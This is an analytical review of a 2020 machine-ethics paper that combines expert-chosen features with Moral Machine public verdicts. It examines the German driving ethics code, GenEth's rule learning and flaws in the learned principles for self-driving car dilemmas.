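# Awad, Anderson, Anderson and Liao on Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion

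## The problem and the two projects the paper joins

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, say it emphasizes designing machines that could act ethically without human direction. Such machines soon run into conflicts of values. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and the patient refuses. Accepting the refusal respects the patient's autonomy but may allow harm, while calling the doctor may prevent the harm but overrides the patient.

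Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) use this example in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* to introduce a method for settling such conflicts with the public's help. Experts choose which features of a dilemma matter, members of the public judge a set of dilemmas built from those features, and a learning program turns their judgments into a rule for machines and a policy for people.

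The method joins two older projects. Edmond Awad had led the study of the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had built GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases judged by ethicists. Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University had worked with the Andersons on a formal description of machines that act on such principles.

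### Where ethics codes stop

Most public guidance on AI is a list of values. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 include safety, transparency and responsibility. The AI4People forum sorted 47 principles from six initiatives under five headings: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explainability. Awad and colleagues accept these values but criticize the codes for treating each one separately and in the abstract. A manufacturer can learn from the codes that safety and privacy are both good, but not which should take priority when they conflict, or whether the answer changes when the patient is a child. Even a single value can leave the choice open, since a manufacturer that designs a car purely for safety still has to decide how to divide risk among the people inside and around it.

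Their main example is the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which tried to go further than a list. Christoph Luetge, one of its members, recounts in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that the federal transport minister appointed it in July 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, two car-company executives and a bishop. It published twenty rules in June 2017.

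Some of these are firm. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8, by contrast, holds that a real choice between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, and that no one can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 deals with unavoidable accidents in four sentences:

- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, is strictly off limits.
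- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- Parties who take part in generating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

Awad and colleagues find the ban on personal distinctions clear and hard to argue against, but the rest inconclusive. The commission seems to forbid trade-offs based on numbers and then partly permit them. Its commentary resolves some of this contradiction. The commission reasoned that programming a car to minimize casualties is defensible if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but added that the answer may differ when several people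 are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. The members acknowledged that they had not reached full agreement on this and asked for further study.

The commentary on passengers and outsiders is no more definite. Under it, people in a car have no duty to give their lives for others, so their protection does not automatically rank below that of innocent parties, but they must not sacrifice people who have no part in the risk. Awad and colleagues quote Luetge's interpretation that software cannot save the driver unconditionally or always put the driver last. To turn that into code, a programmer would still have to decide whose protection comes first.

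Awad and colleagues find the vagueness understandable, because whatever a committee decides on a contested trade-off, some of its members will have to stand behind a choice they disagree with. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's rules became the basis of Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, which requires an accident-avoidance system but still does not regulate moral dilemmas comprehensively.

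### The Moral Machine

If experts cannot settle such questions, researchers can at least find out what the public thinks. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 to learn how citizens would want self-driving cars to resolve unavoidable crashes (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). They also wanted to get the public discussing moral questions about self-driving cars that it had rarely discussed before, as they explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020).

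Each dilemma shows a visitor two pictures of a car that cannot avoid killing someone. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Each outcome spares one group of one to five characters and kills another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The site draws the characters from a set of twenty that includes children, old people, doctors, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has thirteen dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve test contrasts in gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. In those twelve, the site also randomizes which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

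The designers left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because they wanted visitors to face the hard choice. They also made every death certain, although no real car could predict deaths with certainty.

By the time of the 2018 paper the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. To compare the nine factors, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely respondents were to spare characters with a given attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, list the nine preferences from strongest to weakest:

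1. humans over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. people who obey the law over people who break it
5. people of higher social status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the overweight
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

The strongest preference agrees with the German rule 7. The second gives a clear answer on numbers, a question the commission could not settle. The third directly contradicts rule 9, and the four characters that respondents spared most were a baby, a little girl, a little boy and a pregnant woman. In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues argued that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain its reasons, and should expect a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They did not conclude that policymakers should follow public opinion on age.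 The survey is much less help on passengers against outsiders, the other question the commission left open, because the public's preference for sparing pedestrians is the second weakest of the nine.

All of these figures warrant caution. Visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Most countries agreed on the direction of the preferences but differed considerably in their strength. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. The forced choice matters too. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions*, let people choose to have cars ignore such traits, 92.6% preferred that cars ignore gender.

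Even a perfect survey of this kind would not be enough to decide what a car should do. An average over all scenes shows that people care about how many people are at risk and whether they are obeying the law, but not which should prevail when two jaywalkers are on one side and one law-abiding pedestrian is on the other. Deciding such cases requires a rule about combinations of features.

### GenEth

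The Andersons had been working on rules of this sort for years. Their project website, Machine Ethics, traces the work from a program called Jeremy in 2004, through the medical ethics adviser MedEthEx in 2006, to GenEth. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth as a general analyzer of ethical dilemmas that works through a dialogue with ethicists.

An ethicist gives GenEth a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases. For each case, the ethicist enters the relevant features, the degree to which each action involves them, and the action that ethicists agree is preferable. The program infers duties from the features, which are instructions to maximize or minimize something, such as to minimize harm. One of the Andersons' examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The car should leave the driver in charge if the driver is speeding to get a passenger to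 hospital, but should take over if the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. Given enough cases, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules, to look for a general principle that reproduces all the verdicts.

The dialogue also exposes gaps in the ethicist's description. Suppose two cases are described as having the same features to the same degrees, but the ethicist prefers opposite actions in them. Either one of the verdicts is wrong, or the cases differ in a way the description leaves out. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or make the scale finer.

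To evaluate the results, the Andersons devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and counted how often the answers matched the system's. The questions covered reminders to take medication, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system, and they disagreed with it most often about patients who refuse treatment.

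This evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the score is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the cases on which GenEth had trained. GenEth reproduces its training verdicts by design, so those questions test only whether other ethicists share those verdicts. Only about eleven questions, answered by five people, test whether the learned principles extend to new cases.

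The Andersons also limited GenEth to cases where ethicists agree. They expected these to cover most of what autonomous systems would have to do, and held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Others in the field share this position, but Tolmeijer and colleagues object that keeping a machine from acting is itself a choice with moral consequences. If we keep self-driving cars off the road until philosophers agree, people will die in accidents that the cars could have prevented.

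### What the 2020 paper combines

The 2020 framework removes that limit. Awad and colleagues write that policy experts may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when they cannot reach a consensus. The framework therefore lets public opinion settle cases in which the Andersons had earlier wanted the machine to stop.

The process starts with features that conflict, such as sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians. Researchers turn these into vignettes, which are short scenarios with two possible actions. They use a factorial design, varying the factors systematically so that the vignettes cover the different combinations. For example, if it might matter whether the car has to swerve, the choice between passengers and pedestrians becomes two dilemmas, one in which swerving saves the passengers and one in which it saves the pedestrians. The number of vignettes grows exponentially with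 the number of factors, so researchers have to keep the list of factors short.

Members of the public then say what should happen in each vignette. In the paper's own trial, the verdict for each vignette is the action that most respondents chose. A learning program such as GenEth extracts a principle from these verdicts. The principle can steer a machine as a logical rule, and it can also be put into ordinary language as a policy that people can read and argue about. For the care robot, the authors imagine a policy of notifying the doctor if accepting the patient's refusal would cause any harm or forfeit a substantial benefit.

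Experts choose the features and oversee the process, and the public supplies the verdicts. This is a narrower kind of combining than the paper's title might suggest, because the authors never merge a set of expert verdicts with a set of public ones. Their formal definition of a case allows the verdict to come from either an expert or a member of the public, so the same method could run on both. But in their one application to real data, which uses sixteen Moral Machine dilemmas, every verdict comes from the site's visitors. Ethicists also don't contribute ready-made principles for public opinion to adjust, since the program learns the principle at the end.

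The experts' power lies mostly in choosing the features. If they exclude a feature, it cannot become a reason for preferring one action, however strongly the public feels about it. Experts who followed the German rule 9 would exclude age and gender before anyone voted. The vignettes could still mention both, but they would have to be the same on both sides of a dilemma, with men on both sides, for example, or children on both sides. In their own demonstration, Awad and colleagues include duties concerning both age and gender, though they add in a footnote that they do not specifically defend using their chosen factors to guide policy.

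## How judged cases become a general principle

Once experts have chosen the features, they turn each one into a duty to maximize or minimize it. The care robot's duties are to minimize harm, maximize benefit and maximize the patient's autonomy. Each action then gets a whole number for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it and zero if it does neither. If the duty is to minimize something, the sign flips, so an action that prevents harm gets a positive number.

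A *case* consists of two actions, their scores, and a verdict on which action is preferable. The learning program works with the *differential*, which is the preferred action's scores minus the other action's. Suppose notifying the doctor is preferable to accepting the refusal, and the differential for harm, benefit and autonomy is (1, 0, −2). Notifying then does one point better on harm, the same on benefit, and two points worse on autonomy. Reversing the signs gives the *negative case*, an example of a preference that the finished rule must not produce.

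A *clause* is a list of minimum differentials, and it applies only if an action meets all of them. A *principle* is one or more clauses joined by "or". Awad and colleagues illustrate this with a principle for the robot, writing Δ for a differential. The robot should notify the doctor if:

- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

A negative minimum limits how much worse an action may be on a duty. If the medicine prevents harm and the differential for notifying is (1, 0, −2), the first clause applies, however much worse notifying is for autonomy. If the medicine only relieves symptoms, the differential might be (0, 2, −1), which meets the second clause, or (0, 1, −1), which meets neither.

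The robot's readable policy, to notify the doctor over any harm or a substantial lost benefit, comes from this principle. Awad and colleagues present the policy and the principle as equivalent, but the policy leaves out the condition on autonomy. With a differential of (0, 2, −2), the robot would call the doctor under the policy but not under the principle. Anyone who asked the public to approve the readable version would need to check for gaps like this.

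The paper also defines how a machine uses a principle to choose an action. The machine's perceptions, such as whether it is time for a reminder and whether the patient has refused, make up a situation, which determines one list of scores for each action. One action is strictly preferable to another if at least one clause applies in its favor and none applies in favor of the other. If clauses apply in favor of both actions or neither, the two tie. The machine may take any action that has no strictly preferable alternative.

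### Sixteen driving dilemmas

The paper's main demonstration uses six duties: to maximize the number of persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people spared. In Case 1, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill one woman who is crossing illegally. In the order of the six duties, the scores are:

- swerve: (2 −1 2 2 2 0)
- continue: (1 1 1 −1 −2 0)

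Swerving spares two law-abiding men and sacrifices one woman. Continuing spares the woman and sacrifices the two men, and it scores −1 on legality because she is breaking the law. If swerving is preferable, the differential is its scores minus those for continuing, which gives (1 −2 1 3 4 0). The legality entry, for example, is 2 − (−1) = 3.

The scoring is uneven because the two duties concerning sex subtract deaths from survivors, while the duty concerning persons counts only survivors. If two men die instead of one woman, the male score changes by four points and the persons score by one.

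Awad and colleagues built sixteen such cases. They combined the number of people (one or two), their sex, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car swerves, and then paired each outcome with its complete opposite. This gave eight dilemmas, which they used once with adults and once with children.

To show how the learning works, they first took the verdicts from a policy they had invented, "Spare legal adults and most children". Under this policy, the law-abiding side survives in the adult cases, and the larger group survives in the children's cases, whether or not it is crossing legally. The table shows the resulting differentials and the learned clause that first accounts for each.

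| Cases | Spared | Killed | Differential (persons, females, adults, legal, males, young) | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 15 | two legal men | one illegal woman | (1 −2 1 3 4 0) | first |
| 3, 9 | one legal man | two illegal women | (−1 −4 −1 3 2 0) | first |
| 5, 13 | one legal woman | two illegal men | (−1 2 −1 3 −4 0) | second |
| 7, 11 | two legal women | one illegal man | (1 4 1 3 −2 0) | second |
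| 2, 16 | two legal boys | one illegal girl | (1 −2 0 3 4 1) | first |
| 4, 10 | two illegal girls | one legal boy | (1 4 0 −3 −2 1) | third |
| 6, 14 | two illegal boys | one legal girl | (1 −2 0 −3 4 1) | third |
| 8, 12 | two legal girls | one illegal boy | (1 4 0 3 −2 1) | second |

The cases have only eight distinct differentials because none of the six duties concerns swerving. The two cases in each row differ only in which group the car would hit by staying on course. If the verdicts in a row had differed, no principle built from these duties could have fitted both.

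### The learning algorithm

The program has to find a principle that is complete, meaning that it covers every positive case, and consistent, meaning that it covers no negative case. A clause covers a case if the differential meets all of its minimums. The algorithm, which the paper calls Inductive Concept Learning, works as follows:

1. Start a clause with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so that it covers all the cases, positive and negative.
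2. Raise the minimums in small steps until the clause covers no negative case but still covers at least one positive case.
3. Add the clause to the principle and set aside the positive cases it covers.
4. If any positive cases remain, start a new clause.

A smaller example from Anderson and Anderson shows why a principle may need more than one clause. In it, a car that can take control from its driver has duties to prevent collisions, stay in its lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in charge. The differential is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 excludes the negative case, so the first principle is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

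In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The differential is (0, 2, −2), which the first principle does not cover. GenEth then learns two clauses. One requires at least −1 on both lane-keeping and autonomy, and the other requires at least 1 on lane-keeping. Together they cover both verdicts and neither of their negatives.

In the sixteen driving cases, the lowest differential is −4, so the first clause starts as (−4 −4 −4 −4 −4 −4). The first negative case to exclude is (−1 2 −1 −3 −4 0), the reverse of Case 1. The program excludes it by raising the minimum for legality to −2, just above that case's −3. Raising the minimum for males to −3 would also have excluded it. The paper says only that the program raises the minimums "systematically", and raising them in a different order could produce a different principle.

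After it has dealt with all the negative cases, the program arrives at three clauses. One action is preferable to another if:

- Δlegal ≥ −2, Δmale ≥ 2 and Δyoung ≥ 0, or
- Δfemale ≥ −3, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ 0, or
- Δfemale ≥ −3 and Δyoung ≥ 1.

The rule omits minimums that stay at −4, since every case meets them. It therefore does not depend on the numbers of persons and adults.

Recalculating from the sixteen cases confirms that this principle is complete and consistent. It also shows an error in the April 2020 manuscript, which lists the first clause's cases as 1, 2, 3, 5, 14 and 16 instead of 1, 2, 3, 9, 15 and 16. Case 5 has a male differential of −4 and Case 14 has a legality differential of −3, so neither meets the clause. The error does not affect the result, because the second clause covers Case 5 and the third covers Case 14.

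### A shorter rule that fits the same verdicts

Awad and colleagues describe such principles as "most general specifications", meaning that the program restricts them only as far as it must to exclude the negative cases. They expect this generality to make the principles useful for cases outside the training set. The learned principle does not fit the description, because a shorter and more general one also works:

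- Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ 0, or
- Δyoung ≥ 1.

In every adult case, the preferred action has a legality differential of 3 and a young differential of 0, so the first clause covers it. The negative has −3 on legality and 0 on young, so neither clause covers it. In every children's case, the preferred action has a young differential of 1, which meets the second clause, and the negative has −1, which meets neither. The conditions on males and females are unnecessary.

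They can still change what a car does. Suppose a car must kill either a girl who is crossing illegally or two men who are crossing legally. If we score adults against children as the paper does in a later example, sparing the girl gives 2 on females and 2 on young. The third clause applies and no clause favors the men, so the car spares the girl. If the child is instead a boy and the adults are women, sparing the boy gives −4 on females, so the third clause fails, and the other two fail on legality. No clause favors the women either, because saving them means sacrificing a child. The rule therefore favors neither the boy nor the women, although sex was not part of the policy behind the training verdicts.

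In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, an article on their medical adviser MedEthEx, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) acknowledged that their method does not produce a unique answer, because other sets of clauses could cover the same cases. They described MedEthEx as biased toward constraining as few duties as possible, but the 2020 run constrains more than it needs to.

The minimum for legality causes a different problem. Every dilemma the program learned from sets one person against two, so the legality differential is always 3 or −3, and any minimum from −2 to 3 would fit the verdicts equally well. The program set the minimum at −2. Suppose a car must choose between one law-abiding adult and one adult jaywalker. Sparing the law-abiding person gives a differential of 1 − (−1) = 2, and sparing the jaywalker gives −2. Both meet the minimum, so the second clause applies in both directions.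 The two actions therefore tie, even though this is the simplest case of the policy the program learned from, which was to spare law-abiding adults.

A minimum of 1 would fit all sixteen verdicts and settle this case correctly. The more general clause covers more differentials, but if it covers both a differential and its reverse, the only result is a tie.

### Choosing among more than two actions

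A machine often has more than two options. Awad and colleagues propose sorting the possible actions by using the principle to compare them in pairs, so that the preferable ones rank highest. In their example, everyone on the road is crossing illegally. Swerving left kills two men, continuing kills one girl, and swerving right kills two women.

When the program compares left with continue, swerving left scores (1 1 −2 0 −2 1) and continuing scores (2 −1 2 0 2 −1). The differential is (−1 2 −4 0 −4 2), which meets the second and third clauses. Right against continue gives (−1 −1 −4 0 0 2), which meets the same two. In the reverse comparisons, continuing has a differential of −2 on young and meets no clause, so both swerves are strictly preferable to it. Left against right gives (0 4 0 0 −4 0), which meets the second clause, and right against left gives (0 −4 0 0 4 0), which meets the first,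 so the two swerves tie and the car may take either. This agrees with the invented policy, since the girl survives both ways.

The calculation departs from the paper's formal definition, which gives each action a single list of scores in a given situation. Swerving left scores (1 1 −2 0 −2 1) when compared with continuing but (2 2 2 0 −2 0) when compared with swerving right, because Awad et al. count as spared only the people whom the rival action would kill. Scoring each action by its own victims would fix this without changing the ranking in this example.

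A more serious difficulty concerns the sorting itself. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, one that sorts actions into ranked groups whose members are equally preferable. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A should tie with C. The learned principle breaks this requirement. Take three actions that score −2, 0 and 2 on legality and are otherwise equal:

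- The first and second differ by 2, so the second clause applies in both directions and they tie.
- The second and third also differ by 2, so they tie as well.
- The third beats the first by 4. The reverse differential is −4, which meets no clause, so the third is strictly preferable.

A sorting routine that starts with the actions in this order and compares only neighbors would find two ties and leave the worst action at the top. The paper's formal definition of an acceptable action is safer because it requires comparing the action with every alternative, which rules out the first action. But the definition still lets the machine choose the second action over the third.

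This fault comes from the particular bounds, not from clauses in general. If the shorter rule required a legality differential of at least 1, it would amount to choosing the option that spares more young people and using legality to break ties, which is a transitive ordering. The 2006 article left open whether the relationships between duties are transitive.

### Why inductive logic programming

The simplest alternative would be to give each duty a weight, add up the weighted scores and choose the action with the highest total. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a robot from the Bristol Robotics Lab that simulates the consequences of its options, scores them on measures such as how close people are to danger, and combines the scores in a weighted sum. GenEth instead divides the space of possible differentials into regions and attaches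 a preference to each.

Awad and colleagues reject weights because they believe that duties trade off in non-linear ways, so that a point of autonomy, for instance, need not have the same value in every case. The four training cases for MedEthEx bear this out. They concern whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights on preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy:

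- In Case 1 a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, and the worker should accept. The differential (−4, −4, 3) requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*).
- In Case 3 a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer, and the worker should try again. The differential (2, 2, −2) requires *n* + *b* > *a*.

Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy's weight is zero or positive. The other two cases require *a* > *b* and 2*b* > *a*, which rules out a negative weight, so no set of weights fits all four verdicts.

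This proof depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal produced an autonomy differential of 6 instead of 3, weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all four verdicts. Since the scores are only rough grades of how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, it is hard to justify choosing 3 over 6. The driving demonstration doesn't need non-linear rules either. A weight of 1 on legality and 4 on young people, with zero on everything else, reproduces all sixteen invented verdicts.

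The authors' other main reason is that people can inspect the result. When a machine acts, its designers can identify the clause that applied and trace it to the cases that produced it. In the three-option example, they could explain a swerve by pointing to the third clause and support that clause with Cases 4, 6, 10 and 14, in which the larger group of children survived. Support vector machines, a statistical method that can also handle non-linear data, offer almost no explanation of this kind. Programs can extract rules from them, but those rules may overlap or leave gaps. Anderson and Anderson add that statistical methods suit ethics poorly because ethicists agree on so few cases.

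The advantage is real, but an explanation can't be better than the clause it relies on. A full account of the third clause would have to mention a limit on how many more females an action may sacrifice, and that limit has nothing to do with the policy that produced the verdicts.

Decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of questions, are also easy to inspect. Awad and colleagues reject them because, in the earlier work on GenEth, the rule from a decision tree covered fewer new cases and was harder to read. On the sixteen invented verdicts, a decision tree would do better. If it chose its questions by information gain, the standard measure, it would use only questions about young people and legality and arrive at the transitive version of the shorter rule. That rule would cover fewer differentials than the three learned clauses but settle cases that they leave tied.

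The method also uses little of the expressive power of inductive logic programming, which can learn relations between objects as well as limits on numbers. Anderson and Anderson argue that ethical principles don't need more expressive power. Awad and colleagues similarly consider formal systems of obligation and argument too general for the task, and point out that their method can learn its rules from cases.

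Some researchers still prefer argument-based systems because these systems leave the final choice to a person. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, build arguments from ethical principles and the facts of a situation, and work out which arguments conflict. They weight the facts but deliberately do not weight the principles beforehand. The system lists the possible resolutions with their weights, and the user decides how serious a violation to accept.

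## What the Moral Machine data produced

Awad and colleagues first tried the method on an invented policy. They then kept the same sixteen dilemmas but took the verdicts from visitors to the Moral Machine. Each dilemma has two pedestrians on one side and one on the other, with one side crossing legally and the other illegally.

About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 responses from June 2016 to December 2018, with 400 to 1,800 for each dilemma. Like the site's visitors in general, the respondents were mostly young, male and college-educated. The authors chose majority voting because it is simple and easy to interpret.

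Awad et al. do not report the margins, so a dilemma on which 90% agreed counts as much as one that split 51 to 49. Random sampling error alone is about five percentage points in either direction with 400 responses and about two with 1,800.

The totals are puzzling. If only 1,200 people took part, a dilemma with 1,800 responses must include about 600 from people who had already answered it. The number of people may be a mistake.

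The site's ordinary sessions also could not have produced so many responses to these sixteen dilemmas. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues explain that dilemmas testing gender had equal numbers on both sides, while dilemmas testing numbers had the same characters on both sides plus extras on one. Two men against one woman fits neither pattern. It could appear only as the single fully random dilemma in a session, which had about 14 billion possible combinations of characters. Any one combination should have come up a few times at most in the whole project. People must have reached these sixteen dilemmas some other way, which the April 2020 manuscript does not describe.

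Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative and say that a nationally representative one would be better. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might fear. For the 2018 data, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. Most of the preferences barely changed, but the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers did change. The check assumes that people who visit such a site think like non-visitors who match them on those four traits. The 2020 paper reports no similar check for the sixteen dilemmas.

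Pooling respondents from around the world also hides differences between countries. People in every country preferred to spare the law-abiding, but Awad and colleagues found that this preference was stronger in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law. They expected that people in the Netherlands and Singapore would readily accept cars programmed to put jaywalkers at a disadvantage, but that such cars might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain.

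### The law-abiding side won every time

The majority verdicts match the invented policy in twelve cases and reverse it in Cases 4, 6, 10 and 14. In those four, one child is crossing legally and two illegally, and the majority saved the one child where the invented policy saves the two. The majority therefore saved the law-abiding side in all sixteen dilemmas, even though this meant killing two people to save one in eight of them.

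That pattern is clear and unlikely to be due to chance. The law-abiding side won whether it was larger or smaller, male or female, or made up of adults or children.

From these verdicts the program learned two clauses. One action is preferable to another if:

- Δfemale ≥ −3, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1, or
- Δlegal ≥ −2, Δmale ≥ 2 and Δyoung ≥ −1.

Awad and colleagues summarize the policy as "spare the legal over the illegal". They say one can see this by inspecting the data, which is evidently how they found it, since the two clauses don't read that way.

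Awad et al. checked the clauses by applying them to a car with three options. Continuing kills one woman who is crossing legally, swerving left kills two male jaywalkers, and swerving right kills two female jaywalkers. The two swerves tie, and both are preferable to continuing, so the law-abiding woman survives, which agrees with the summary.

The clauses are more complicated than necessary to match the verdicts. The preferred action's legality differential is 3 in all sixteen positive cases, and the differential is −3 in all sixteen negative cases. The single condition Δlegal ≥ −2 therefore covers every positive case and no negative one.

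The conditions on sex offset each other. The first clause's limit on females excludes four cases in which one man or boy survives and two women or girls die, so the program must include the second clause to cover them. The condition on young people has no effect in training, because no positive or negative case has a differential below −1 on that duty.

But it can determine who dies in cases outside the training set. Suppose a car must kill either a man crossing legally or a boy crossing illegally. If we score adults against children as the paper does in its earlier three-option example, sparing the man gives a differential of 2 on legality and −2 on young people. Both clauses require at least −1 on young people, so neither applies. Sparing the boy gives −2 on legality and 2 on young people, so the first clause applies and the car kills the man, who was crossing legally.

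No dilemma here put a child against an adult, so nobody voted on this result, though many people might approve of it, given how strongly the public favored the young in 2018. The result comes from a condition that the verdicts did not require, and it contradicts the policy the rule is supposed to express.

The rule also goes well beyond the votes on numbers, in which respondents were asked only to weigh two lives against one. Neither clause limits how many more people an action may kill, so the car would kill five male jaywalkers to save one law-abiding man.

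### Why numbers lost to legality

In the 2018 results, the preference for saving more people was stronger than the preference for saving the law-abiding. In this paper, saving the law-abiding took priority whenever the two conflicted. Awad and colleagues say they did not necessarily expect the results to match, because the sixteen dilemmas are a special subset of the data. They attribute this partly to the framework, in which experts decide which features the vignettes include.

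This warning is reasonable, but it does not explain the reversal, since both studies included numbers and legality. A better clue is in the 2018 paper, where the larger group had one to four extra characters. Awad and colleagues report that two extra characters had about the average effect. One extra character had a smaller effect. The groups in the sixteen dilemmas always differ by one character, so the dilemmas test the preference for saving more characters where it is weakest.

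The two averages also came from different sets of scenes. Awad and colleagues measured the effect of legality only where one group of pedestrians was crossing legally and another illegally. They measured the effect of numbers across all dilemmas about numbers, including those with passengers and those with no crossing signals. People may care less about numbers when they can see that the larger group is breaking the law. The people who answered the sixteen dilemmas may also have differed from other visitors. The margins would help to separate these explanations, because a narrow majority for legality would fit the 2018 averages much better than a large one.

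### What if people had cared about swerving?

The sixteen dilemmas are eight pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ only in which side the car saves by swerving. None of the six duties concerns swerving, so a principle can fit both versions only if they get the same verdict.

The majority gave the same verdict in both versions of all eight dilemmas. If most people had saved the law-abiding man in Case 3, where the car does so by staying on course, but not in Case 9, where it has to swerve, their verdicts would have contradicted each other. The learning algorithm as published cannot resolve such a contradiction. It adds clauses until it has covered every positive case, so it would never finish.

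A reversal of this kind was unlikely but possible. In the 2018 data, the public preferred staying on course by only six percentage points. If the same preference applied here, it would have raised support for the law-abiding side by about three points when staying on course saved them and lowered it by about three when swerving saved them. That is enough to reverse a verdict only if opinion is almost evenly divided, and sampling error could do the same.

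When a contradiction arises in GenEth's dialogue with an ethicist, the ethicist can explain what the description left out. Researchers who have finished a survey can't ask its respondents for that explanation. They could have accounted for swerving, because they had varied it themselves and one of the paper's earlier examples includes a duty to minimize it. Adding that duty would have made all sixteen differentials distinct. But if respondents had reacted to something in the pictures that nobody had recorded, the researchers would have had to guess what it was and run the survey again.

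### Find-S, the algorithm for readable policy

Awad and colleagues recognize that their general clauses don't state the policy clearly. They argue that general principles suit machines, while specific principles make better statements of policy because they go no further than the training cases require. To get a specific principle, they use a second algorithm, Find-S:

1. Start with a single clause in which every minimum is at its highest value, (4 4 4 4 4 4). It covers nothing.
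2. Take the first positive case. Wherever it falls short of a minimum, lower that minimum to the case's own value.
3. Do the same with each remaining positive case.

The result is a list of the lowest value that any positive case has on each duty. Find-S does not use the negative cases.

In the manuscript's example, Case 1 turns the clause into (1 −2 1 3 4 0). Case 2 lowers the minimum for adults to 0, and Case 3 lowers several more. Case 4 lowers the minimum for legality from 3 to −3. After Case 5 the clause is (−1 −4 −1 −3 −4 0), and the remaining eleven cases leave it unchanged.

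The error is visible at Case 4, where the Moral Machine majority saved the law-abiding child, which gives a differential of 3 on legality. The step uses −3, which comes from the invented policy, under which the two jaywalking children survive. The whole example uses the invented verdicts, although the authors present the clause as a clearer statement of the Moral Machine policy. They take it to mean that an action may sacrifice more people as long as it does better on legality, but the clause allows an action to do three points worse on legality, the lowest score possible in any of the sixteen dilemmas.

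The clause also fails on the invented verdicts. The authors say it covers no negative cases, but it covers eight of the sixteen, one for every dilemma with adults. For example, when two law-abiding men face one female jaywalker, the clause applies in favor of both sides and the car may kill either. Against the real verdicts, it covers twelve negative cases and misses four positive ones.

The authors based their claim on a guarantee from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). In the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell shows that the result of Find-S will exclude all negative examples if the examples contain no errors and the algorithm can express the rule to be learned. This holds because Find-S produces the most specific clause that covers the positive examples. If the true rule is also a single clause, it covers everything that the Find-S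 clause covers and possibly more. The true rule covers no negative examples, so the Find-S clause can't either.

The invented policy does not meet the second condition. It puts legality first for adults and numbers first for children. No single clause can express both, because any clause that covers all sixteen positive cases must have minimums at least as low as those of the Find-S clause. It must therefore also cover the eight negative cases that the Find-S clause wrongly covers.

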